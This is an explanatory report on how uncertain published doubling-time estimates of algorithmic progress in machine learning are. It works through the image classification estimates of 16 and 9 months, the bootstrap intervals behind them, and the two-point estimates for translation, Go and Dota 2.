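# Statistical uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic progress, and whether AI domains really differ

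## What a doubling time measures and what its confidence interval covers

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement that comes from better methods, such as new network architectures, better optimisers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers mostly measure it by fixing a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at naming the objects in photographs, and estimating how quickly the computation needed to reach that level falls from year to year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early and much-cited example, found that matching the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019.

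Forecasts have since used such rates as inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more hardware. Learning the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the model's answer, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates a doubling time of about nine months for image classification, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates about eight months for language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The two estimates are close, but both intervals are wide and extend much further above the estimate, towards slower progress, than below it. Most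 of this follows from how a doubling time is calculated.

### Units and conversions

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If a developer uses 10²¹ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year, the effective compute is 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

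This definition assumes that the same multiplier applies to training runs of every size. In a newsletter essay on software progress, the research group Epoch AI illustrates this with a curve of capability against compute that shifts sideways without changing its slope, and concedes that the picture is oversimplified. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, uses effective compute as its central input and lists the same simplification among its limitations.

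The doubling time is how long better algorithms alone take to double effective compute. Over the same period, the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance halves, so some papers report the same number as a halving time. A doubling time of T months means 12/T doublings a year, which multiplies effective compute by 2^(12/T) each year.

| Doubling time (months) | Doublings per year | Yearly multiple | Natural log of the multiple |
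|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 8.0× | 2.08 |
| 8.4 | 1.43 | 2.7× | 0.99 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 2.5× | 0.92 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 2.0× | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.7× | 0.52 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 1.4× | 0.35 |

Economists tend to prefer the last column, because rates in that form add up when their causes multiply.

Some studies report only a total gain over several years. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of that gain by the number of years gives the doublings per year. The 44-fold gain of Hernandez and Brown is 5.5 doublings in seven years, or one every 15.4 months. They report 16 months, and rounding and exact dates could explain the difference. The conversion works on any factor, so it can make unlike quantities look comparable. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) sets the 44-fold AlexNet figure beside a 280-fold fall, over two years, in the cost of running a model that performs like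 GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge test. That fall comes to about four doublings a year. But the AlexNet figure counts training operations while the other tracks the price of use, and the paper warns against comparing them directly.

The algorithmic share is the fraction of total progress that an analyst credits to better algorithms. In its simplest form, it is the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the log growth rate of effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives annual growth of about 5× in training compute for the largest models and 2× to 6× in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithmic gain of 2× makes the share ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln 5), or 30%, and a gain of 6× makes it 53%. Tadepalli does the same calculation with other inputs and gets 46%, with a range of 31% to 71%. That range reflects uncertainty only about the algorithmic rate, since the calculation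 treats the growth of compute as known. Another kind of share divides up the improvement in the score instead of the growth in effective compute. The two shares can differ, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

### The doubling time as a ratio

The simplest equation that yields a doubling time is

performance = a + b × year + c × log(compute)

Each row of the dataset gives one AI model's score, date and training compute. The coefficient b is the gain in score per year at constant compute, which the analyst attributes to algorithms. The coefficient c is the gain in score per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, at a constant date.

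Now hold performance fixed and let T years pass. The date term adds b × T to the score. Halving the compute takes away c × ln 2. The two cancel when b × T = c × ln 2, so

T = ln 2 × c / b

With invented values of b = 0.097 and c = 0.10, the doubling time is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula for compute, and their full equation adds a second term of the same form for the amount of training data.

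The score can be in percentage points or some other unit, because the unit cancels. The estimate depends on c as much as on b, so estimating how fast algorithms are improving with this method also requires knowing how much extra compute improves performance.

### Why date and compute are hard to separate

Both coefficients are estimated from the same historical data, in which compute grew over time. As an extreme case, suppose every developer doubles compute exactly twice a year and scores rise by 0.24 a year. Let k be the gain in score per doubling of compute, so that k = c × ln 2 and the doubling time is k / b. Then any values of b and k with b + 2k = 0.24 fit the data perfectly.

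| Gain per year from algorithms (b) | Gain per doubling of compute (k) | Total gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 6 months |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 8.4 months |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 30 months |
| 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 | none: no algorithmic progress |

More data that follows the same trend would not help, but a model that departs from it would, such as a small one from a late year or an unusually large one from an early year. Real datasets contain some of these models, so the estimate is possible but depends heavily on them. In an ordinary regression with these two predictors, a correlation of 0.9 between date and log compute makes the standard error of each coefficient 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation. At 0.95 the factor is 3.2. A fit that attributes too much progress to compute also attributes too little to the date, so the ratio of the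 coefficients varies more than either coefficient does. Ho and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their study, since scaling and algorithmic improvements historically arrived together.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of text against date. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, and it is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A slope against date alone is b + k × (doublings of compute per year), where b is the yearly change at fixed compute and k is the change per doubling of compute. The acceleration could therefore come from better algorithms, faster growth in compute, or both, and the slope alone can't show which.

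### Why the intervals are lopsided

Suppose an analyst estimates a rate of 1.4 doublings a year, with a symmetric 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.3. Dividing 12 months by each rate gives a doubling time of 8.6 months, with an interval from about 5 to 24 months. The short end is less than four months from the central estimate, and the long end is more than fifteen months away. This asymmetry comes from the conversion, not the data, because the division spreads out the slow rates and bunches the fast ones together. The published interval for image classification has a similar shape.

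With slightly worse data, the estimated rate might be 1.4 plus or minus 1.6 doublings per year, an interval from −0.2 to 3.0 that includes zero. The fast end is still a doubling time of 4 months. A rate of zero means efficiency never doubles, and a rate of −0.2 means it halves every five years, which is a doubling time of −60 months. The data are therefore compatible with any doubling time above 4 months or below −60 months, so the doubling time has no finite upper bound.

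Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they refitted their equation to language models that do not use the transformer, the architecture behind most current systems. The central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval was −30.6 to 34.8 months. This interval makes no sense as an ordinary range, because it includes a doubling time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, and excludes 40 months, which would only mean slow progress. If its ends are percentiles of the refitted doubling times, as they are elsewhere in the paper, then cutting off the tails removed the refits with rates closest to zero, whose doubling times are very large, whether positive or negative. The paper rightly calls the result statistically insignificant, though an interval for the rate would have been easier to interpret.

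Skew also makes the mean doubling time differ from the median. Suppose three rates are equally likely: 0.5, 1.4 and 2.3 doublings a year. The median doubling time is 8.6 months, but the mean is 12.6 because the slowest rate gives a doubling time of 24 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a mean of nine months and Ho and colleagues a median of eight, so the two figures are close but are different statistics.

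One remedy is to work with logarithms. Tadepalli converts each published interval into a standard deviation on a log scale and models the rate as log-normal. The published intervals are roughly symmetric on that scale, with geometric means of 8.4 months for the interval from 5 to 14 months and 10 months for the interval from 4 to 25. However, a log-normal rate can never be zero or negative. That is probably harmless when the data clearly show progress, but when they do not, using a log-normal means assuming there was progress when that is still in doubt.

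### What the bootstrap does

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if the statistical model is right, produces intervals containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples. There is no simple formula for such an interval when the estimate is a ratio of two correlated coefficients in a nonlinear equation, and both studies use the bootstrap. The analyst draws 120 AI models at random with replacement from a dataset of, say, 120, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the equation to this resample, records the doubling time, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval.

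This method handles skew well because it assumes no particular shape for the errors. It is weaker at the ends of the interval, which cut off 2.5% of the refits on each side. Both studies drew 100 resamples, so each end depends on only the two or three most extreme refits.

For the invented rate of 1.4 ± 0.9, suppose the refitted rates follow a normal distribution and the analyst takes the third-slowest of 100 refits as the long end of the interval. In 95% of such runs, the long end would land between 17 and 48 months, and the short end, the third-fastest refit, between 4.7 and 5.8 months. Two analysts with the same data and the same equation could therefore publish upper limits of about a year and a half and four years, purely because of chance in the resampling. Ten thousand resamples would put 250 refits in each tail and remove nearly all of this variation. The interval would be more repeatable,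 though no narrower on average.

Unstable fits make the ends of the interval even less reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu found that their equations often had several far-apart solutions that fitted almost equally well. Depending on the exact equation, 2% to 5% of resamples settled on a different solution from the main one. In a set of 100 resamples, that is two to five refits, about as many as determine where the interval ends. Erdil and Besiroglu added mild prior assumptions about the size of the coefficients, partly to control this instability.

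The bootstrap also treats the rows as independent, but they are not quite, because models from the same paper share code, data and the skill of the people who tuned them. Both studies therefore keep at most three models per paper. Ho and colleagues estimated the correlation between errors within a paper at around 0.45, which means three models give about as much information about an average as 1.6 independent ones. As a check, they also resampled whole papers instead of single models, which accounts for this correlation.

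### Sampling error, measurement error and structural uncertainty

Sampling error is the uncertainty that arises because the dataset contains these particular AI models and not others. The bootstrap simulates it by resampling the dataset. The "repeated samples" are somewhat imaginary here, since the history of computer vision happened once and nobody drew its papers at random, but resampling does show how much the estimate depends on a few influential data points.

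Measurement error is uncertainty about the entries in each row, and it is greatest for training compute. Most papers on image classification do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer it. They either counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the number of training passes, or multiplied the hours of processor time by the processor's top speed and a utilisation rate, which they often set at 30% because they had no better figure. If the true utilisation was 45%, an entry that assumes 30% is too low by a third.

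Random mistakes of this kind shift the interval as well as widening it. Noise in a predictor weakens its apparent effect, so k comes out too small, and because compute rises with date, the date coefficient b comes out too large to compensate. In the second row of the table of possible fits, b = 0.10, k = 0.07 and the true doubling time is 8.4 months. If noise makes up a fifth of the variation in recorded log compute that remains once the time trend is removed, the fit tends towards k = 0.056 and b = 0.128, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The bootstrap interval would lie around 5.3 months, because every resample contains the same kind of noise.

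Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the equation above describes the process. The equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate for a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu chose that assumption because they had too little data to fit a more flexible model, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. An interval of 4 to 25 months is therefore a range for one average rate, not a measure of how much the rate varied from year to year.

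The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on a given date, which is untrue. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if developers with better algorithms also train larger models, the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms. The estimate of c is then too high, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with better algorithms train smaller models, both errors are reversed. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that this could be "quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own language-model study, and that the true growth rate may be as much as nine times slower than the published one. Resampling would not reveal the error, because every refit makes the same assumption.

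A published interval normally covers the sampling error for one equation and any measurement error that shows up as scatter. It leaves out steady bias in the measurements and structural uncertainty. Some studies pool refits from several equations, which captures a little structural uncertainty, but only as much as the equations differ from one another. In its summary of the language-model study, Epoch AI says it tried dozens of equations, found a wide range of values compatible with them, and has no settled view of which equation is most appropriate.

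## Image classification estimates of 16 and 9 months

The two best-known estimates for image classification both use ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in about 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million images for training. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which its first guess is right, and its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right answer is among its first five guesses. Hernandez and Brown retrained old and new models and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy, which gave a doubling time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu collected results from published papers and fitted an equation to them, which gave nine months.

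### Retraining models to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which AlexNet reached in their own training run. For most models, they used public example code for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and kept nearly all of its suggested settings. They calculated training compute by multiplying the number of operations per image, the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set), and the number of epochs a model needed to match AlexNet. AlexNet took 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4, and each of its epochs used about half as many operations. Multiplying the 22-fold reduction in epochs by the twofold reduction in operations per epoch gives the 44-fold gain.

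They measured 16 models this way, but the trend comes from the six that needed less compute than anything before them.

| Model | Year | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44× |

The other ten models set no record. VGG-11 (2014) and Wide ResNet-50 (2016) needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and ResNet-50, a widely used design, needed only 2.2 times less compute.

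Hernandez and Brown give no confidence interval for the 16 months, and one is hard to construct for a trend in records. A record tends to be lower when more models are tried, and their list has one model from 2012 but several from most later years. The records also depend on which models they knew about. In *AI and efficiency*, its announcement of the result, OpenAI acknowledged that it had probably missed some efficiency records and asked researchers to send them in.

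Their figures do allow a rough interval. A straight line through the logarithms of the six record gains, with each model dated by the year of its paper, gives a doubling time of 16.1 months. The scatter around that line is a poor measure of uncertainty, because records can only improve. A line through all 16 models gives 14.3 months, with a 95% interval of 10 to 23 months. This second estimate describes the typical model on their list, not the best one. It also assumes the 16 models are independent, which is generous because three are ResNets and three are ShuffleNets.

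Every gain is measured relative to a single run of AlexNet, which adds uncertainty separate from scatter. That run had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy by epoch 62, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that if the original developers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30-fold, or a doubling every 17 months over seven years. The dates matter about as much, because the text describes the period as seven years but a summary table lists it as six, and a 44-fold gain in six years is a doubling every 13 months.

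An adjustment to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, could matter more. The rate normally drops in steps during training, but Hernandez and Brown smoothed those steps for every model except AlexNet. Under the stepped schedule, many models had reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the rate fell tenfold. The smooth schedule often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain in six years is a doubling every 15.5 months. The doubling time would be 20 months if the gain had been half as large, and 27 months if it had been a quarter as large.

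Other choices probably made progress look slower than it was. Developers tune models for their final accuracy, so AlexNet was the only model on the list tuned for the target, AlexNet-level accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50 to suit that target, it needed 2.1 times less compute. They also believe that the AlexNet code they used started training from better initial values than the original, which would make the baseline too efficient. The biases in the estimate run in both directions, and nobody has measured their net effect.

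To check whether the result depended on the accuracy target, they repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's top-five accuracy of 92.9%. EfficientNet reached that level with about ten times less compute than ResNet-50, and they report a doubling time of 17 months. The rounded figures they list, a tenfold reduction over four years, would give 14 months. Both values are close to the AlexNet result, but this comparison uses only two models.

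### Data from published papers

Erdil and Besiroglu built on an earlier dataset by Thompson and colleagues. Their paper reports 124 models, but Epoch AI's summary gives the number they used as a hundred. Exclusions may account for the difference. They kept at most three models per paper and left out re-implementations of older models, whose reported accuracies they found unreliable. They also excluded models from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs, because such models probably respond differently to scale. EfficientNet, the last point in Hernandez and Brown's trend, gets much of its efficiency from such a search.

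The two studies' figures for training compute differ even for AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu, who had to reconstruct most of their figures, put it at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Hernandez and Brown's entries for the PyTorch version come to about 2.7 × 10¹⁷, assuming the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

Most of the models are from later years, so there are few early ones from which to estimate the trend. More than half were trained on the same 1.28 million images, as one of the researchers explained in the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post presenting the paper. This makes the effect of more data especially hard to estimate.

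### An equation with two bottlenecks

The fitted equation multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

Accuracy means top-1 accuracy. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and data are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The model adds random error on the log-odds scale, which keeps accuracy between 0 and 100%.

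The fitted values α₁ = 0.889 and β₁ = 1.783 give σ(C) = 0.71 and σ(D) = 0.86 for AlexNet in 2012. Their product is the predicted accuracy, 61%, which is close to the 63% or so that AlexNet achieved. More compute could raise σ(C) towards 1, but accuracy could not pass 86% without more data or better use of it. With the same compute and data in 2020, the predicted accuracy is 78%, and the two year terms account for the whole difference.

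When both curves are near 1, the predicted error is roughly the sum of two terms, one shrinking as a power of compute and the other as a power of data. Scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training, have a similar form. The equation assumes that unlimited compute and data would bring accuracy to 100%. This can't be quite right, because 1% to 2% of ImageNet's images are probably mislabeled, as one of the researchers on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes in a comment. Most models' accuracy is well below the limit this sets, so the assumption probably introduces little error.

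Seven quantities are a lot to estimate from about a hundred models. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the equation with no other constraint, the data-scaling coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of bootstrap resamples. They therefore added priors, assumptions that pull each coefficient towards zero unless the data support a value further from zero. The priors on the slopes are normal with a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3), and those on the intercepts have a variance of 1. They chose these variances by leaving out one model at a time and checking which priors best predicted its result.

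The priors' standard deviation of 0.3 is about twice the fitted year and compute slopes, so they affect those two estimates only mildly. But the priors apply to every resample, so the published interval reflects them as well as the data.

### From the coefficients to an interval

| Coefficient | Estimate | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year, compute term (α_year) | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
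| Compute (α_compute) | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| Year, data term (β_year) | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| Data (β_data) | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

Erdil and Besiroglu label these intervals as 95% in the column heading but as 90% in the table note and an appendix. The discrepancy matters most for α_year, the denominator of the doubling time. If its lower bound of 0.028 comes from a 90% interval, a 95% interval would extend even closer to zero.

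Putting the point estimates into the doubling-time formula, ln 2 × α_compute / α_year, gives 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. The published figure of nine months is the mean of the bootstrap refits, 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. A few slow refits could account for the difference from the point estimate. In a set of 100, three with doubling times near 40 months would raise the mean by almost a month.

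Pairing the ends of the two coefficient intervals shows how much the result depends on whether their errors move together.

| α_year | α_compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.212 (high) | 0.075 (low) | 2.9 months |
| 0.212 (high) | 0.229 (high) | 9.0 months |
| 0.028 (low) | 0.075 (low) | 22 months |
| 0.028 (low) | 0.154 (estimate) | 46 months |
| 0.028 (low) | 0.229 (high) | 68 months |

If the errors in the two coefficients were unrelated, refits with α_year near 0.028 would typically have α_compute near its central value, and the upper limit would be around 46 months. The published limit of 25 months is much closer to the row where both coefficients are low. So when the estimate of algorithmic progress was low, the estimated effect of compute must often have been low too, and errors that shrink both coefficients together cancel in the ratio.

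A simple regression on date and compute shows the opposite pattern. The data term may be one reason for the difference. If data happens to account for more of the progress in a resample, the compute term accounts for less, and both of its slopes can shrink.

With only 100 refits, that inference is imprecise. The same paper directly reports α_year/α_compute as 101% a year, with a 95% interval of 25% to 215%. These rates are continuously compounded, so 101% means a yearly multiple of 2.7×. The interval converts to doubling times of 3.9 to 34 months. The gap between upper limits of 25 and 34 months for the same ratio is about the largest that chance in the resampling could produce.

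### How much the accuracy threshold matters

Hernandez and Brown's method requires a target accuracy, and Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result depends heavily on which target is chosen. They argue that algorithms look less important when the target is easy, because early models could have reached it with a moderate increase in compute. Early models might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms would then look responsible for nearly all the progress.

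Their appendix gives halving times for five targets without describing the calculation. Their fitted equation, when applied to a 2017 model with the standard 1.28 million images, gives values very close to the first four.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in the appendix | Fitted equation, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 7.4 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 6.7 months |
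| 84% | 5.35 months | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months | no solution |

The halving time changes more than tenfold from the top row to the bottom, but nearly all of that change comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by only about 30%.

The equation shows why the last row is so extreme. At a fixed accuracy and a fixed amount of data, the halving time is

T = ln 2 × α_compute / (α_year + β_year × (1 − σ(D)) / (1 − σ(C)))

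The second part of the denominator is the compute that developers save because algorithms also use data better, which raises the accuracy ceiling. This saving is small at accuracies far below the ceiling. Close to the ceiling, σ(C) has to be almost 1, so 1 − σ(C) is tiny and even a slight rise in the ceiling saves an enormous amount of compute. With 2012 methods and AlexNet's data, the equation implies that 80% accuracy would take about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, and 84% would take hundreds of millions of times as much as AlexNet. It also implies that no amount of compute would be enough for 88% until about 2023, when the required compute becomes finite and starts to fall.

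If β_year were zero, every target would have the same halving time of 8.1 months. The estimate of β_year is 0.019, and its interval includes zero. So if the appendix values come from the fitted equation, as the match suggests, the tenfold range is weak evidence about how the halving time would change if someone retrained real models to a harder target. Hernandez and Brown's check at ResNet-50's accuracy found little change.

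Very hard targets still pose a practical problem because only recent models reach them. Any trend would be estimated from a handful of models over a short period, which would by itself make the estimate unstable.

### Whether 16 and 9 months conflict

Epoch AI's summary correctly calls the two results consistent, because 16 months lies inside the interval of 4 to 25 months. But the interval is wide enough to be consistent with almost any plausible rate, and the comparison ignores the error in the 16-month estimate.

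A fairer comparison accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. On a natural logarithmic scale, Erdil and Besiroglu's interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.50, and the rough interval from all 16 of Hernandez and Brown's models to about 0.20. The estimates of 16 and 8.95 months differ by 0.58 on this scale, or 1.1 standard errors of the difference, so the data show no clear conflict. But the 95% interval for the ratio of Hernandez and Brown's doubling time to Erdil and Besiroglu's runs from about 0.6 to 5, so Hernandez and Brown's method could be measuring progress at the same pace as Erdil and Besiroglu's or at a fifth of it. This calculation is approximate because both studies draw on the same history of models.

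Erdil and Besiroglu expected their estimate to be shorter than the 16-month one, and give two reasons. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. But their own halving times at 60% and 70% accuracy, below and above AlexNet's level, are 7.7 and 7.5 months. The easier target lengthens their estimate by less than a month, while the gap between the 16-month and 9-month estimates is about seven months.

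Their other reason is that re-implementations benefit from newer software, such as libraries that run neural networks faster on graphics processors. An old model retrained on new software would then look too efficient. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than hours, and a faster library does not change that count. They list better use of processors among the gains they did not measure. Faster libraries could affect the data of Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated some compute figures from processor time. If later models used their processors more fully than assumed, they used more compute than the dataset shows, and part of the apparent algorithmic progress is an error in the compute figures.

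Random errors in reconstructed compute would also tend to make the fitted doubling time too short. Hernandez and Brown's direct counts largely avoid this problem, so these errors could plausibly explain part of the gap.

The two methods also measure somewhat different kinds of progress. Hernandez and Brown compare the least compute needed to reach a modest accuracy, which models often reach early in training. EfficientNet, for example, passed AlexNet after only 4 epochs. Erdil and Besiroglu use the final accuracy of models at the scale their developers chose, including models trained on far more data than AlexNet. They chose this approach because some methods help only at larger scales. They cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when given only as much compute as a 1989 network. Retraining models to AlexNet's level would miss such gains,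 while a fit to full-scale results would include at least some of them.

Both numbers describe progress on ImageNet, which may be faster than progress in computer vision generally. In the same forum discussion, one of the researchers argued that part of the improvement is "overlearning", in which developers adapt their methods to the benchmark in ways that do not carry over to other images. The researcher cited experiments with adversarially robust training, which makes models resist small deliberate changes to an image. This training lowered accuracy on ImageNet but gave better results after further training on more varied tasks. Overlearning would count as algorithmic progress in either study. The researcher advised against using point estimates of around one doubling a year to forecast when AI will reach human-level general ability.

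No estimate from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced the 2022 figure. *GATE* uses a growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for vision, which is equivalent to a doubling time of about nine months. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also reuse existing rates of progress for vision, and complain that they have only an average growth rate when they need a detailed record of software quality over time. In October 2026, Tadepalli still used the 2022 figure as the only input from vision. Recent forecasts that include computer vision therefore rely on about a hundred models from 2022 or earlier.

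## Games, control tasks and translation, where records are few

Image classification has enough old models with known results to draw a trend. Other fields had far fewer in 2020, when Hernandez and Brown added estimates for machine translation, the board game Go and the video game Dota 2. Each of these estimates compares just two systems, an older one and a newer one that matched it with less training compute.

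| Task | Older system | Newer system | Compute reduction | Stated gap | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English-to-French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

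All four doubling times are much shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet. They warn that the Go and Dota 2 figures cover short periods and mostly reflect one research group's work, so those rates belong to a different regime. They don't give this warning about the translation figures, which rest on just as few data points.

### Translation and the missing residual

Seq2Seq, a neural network system from 2014, scored 34.8 on a standard translation test. The score is in BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with human ones. Training it took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. The smaller of two transformers from 2017 took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in total and reached the older score about 20% of the way through training, so the reduction is

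4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

A factor of 61 is 5.9 doublings, and three years divided by 5.9 is 6.1 months.

Hernandez and Brown give no confidence interval for this figure, and one cannot be calculated from only two data points. An ordinary regression estimates the size of its errors by dividing the sum of the squared residuals (the distances between the points and the fitted line) by n − 2, where n is the number of points. With two points, the line passes through both, so the calculation is zero divided by zero. The bootstrap also fails, because a resample contains either both points, which gives the same line, or one point twice, which does not determine a line.

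A doubling time calculated from only two records can be far from the longer trend, as the ImageNet records show. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of efficiency records, gives a date for each of the six. MobileNet v1 and ShuffleNet v1, published less than three months apart, give a doubling time of 2.7 months, while ShuffleNet v1 and v2, a year apart, give 47 months. Pairs of records between two and four years apart give 13 to 23 months, much closer to the overall 16. If progress in translation was about as uneven, the three-year gap between Seq2Seq and the transformer offers some protection against an extreme estimate, but the one-year gap between GNMT and the transformer offers little.

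The inputs are uncertain as well. The Seq2Seq compute figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of training compute whose estimates are meant to be accurate only within a factor of two or three. The public list also dates all the translation papers to January, but their preprints appeared in September 2014 (Seq2Seq), September 2016 (GNMT) and June 2017 (the transformer).

| Comparison | Compute reduction | Gap | Doubling time |
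|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, as published | 61× | 36 months | 6.1 months |
| Seq2Seq, preprint dates | 61× | 33 months | 5.6 months |
| Seq2Seq compute 3× lower | 20× | 36 months | 8.3 months |
| Seq2Seq compute 3× higher | 182× | 36 months | 4.8 months |
| GNMT, as published | 9× | 12 months | 3.8 months |
| GNMT, preprint dates | 9× | 9 months | 2.8 months |
| GNMT compute 3× lower | 3× | 12 months | 7.6 months |

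A threefold error in compute equals 1.6 doublings. That is about a quarter of the progress since Seq2Seq but half of the progress since GNMT, so the same error distorts the shorter comparison more.

The choice of baseline matters even more than these errors. OpenAI's survey puts one Seq2Seq network at 0.085 or 0.093 petaflop/s-days, depending on the method of calculation (a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). The public list gives 0.465, exactly five times the higher figure, and labels the system an ensemble (several networks that pool their predictions). The ensemble is the right baseline for a score of 34.8, but ensembles use a lot of compute for the accuracy they gain. Using the compute for a single network instead would make the reduction only 12-fold and the doubling time ten months. That would overcorrect, since a single network presumably translates less well and the transformer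 would have matched it earlier in training. The doubling time for a single-network baseline is therefore probably somewhat under ten months.

Both translation estimates also end at the transformer, so neither independently confirms the other. The transformer was not a typical 2017 model, since most later language models build on it. Choosing an endpoint because it was a breakthrough tends to make progress look fast.

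### Go and Dota 2

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from DeepMind, learned Go by playing against themselves. Hernandez and Brown start from an estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which raises the reduction to about eightfold. An eightfold reduction over a year is three doublings of efficiency, or one every four months.

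The one-year gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero is questionable. It fits the 2018 journal version of the AlphaZero paper, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had already reported Go results in December 2017, less than two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. With the shorter gap, the doubling time falls from four months to under three weeks.

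Hernandez and Brown's figure of a 4.4-fold reduction in compute from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero may be too high. They do not specify which version of AlphaGo Zero the figure refers to. In the match that Silver and colleagues describe, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version trained for three days, and they note that AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for far longer. If the figure refers to the longer run, it combines the training compute of a stronger player with the strength of a weaker one, and the true reduction is smaller.

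The compute figures for Dota 2 are unusually good. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the training compute of OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. A second run from scratch, called Rerun, took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days. The ratio of the two is 5.1, with an uncertainty of only about 7% if the margins are standard errors.

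The length of the gap between the two training runs is much less clear. It is two months if measured from the championship match on 13 April to the end of Rerun on 12 June, which gives the published doubling time of 25 days. OpenAI's announcement of the efficiency results puts the gap at three months, which gives 39 days. From the start of one run to the start of the other, the gap is more than ten months, and the doubling time is 4.5 months. Two training runs are too few to define a trend, so the data give no reason to prefer any of these estimates.

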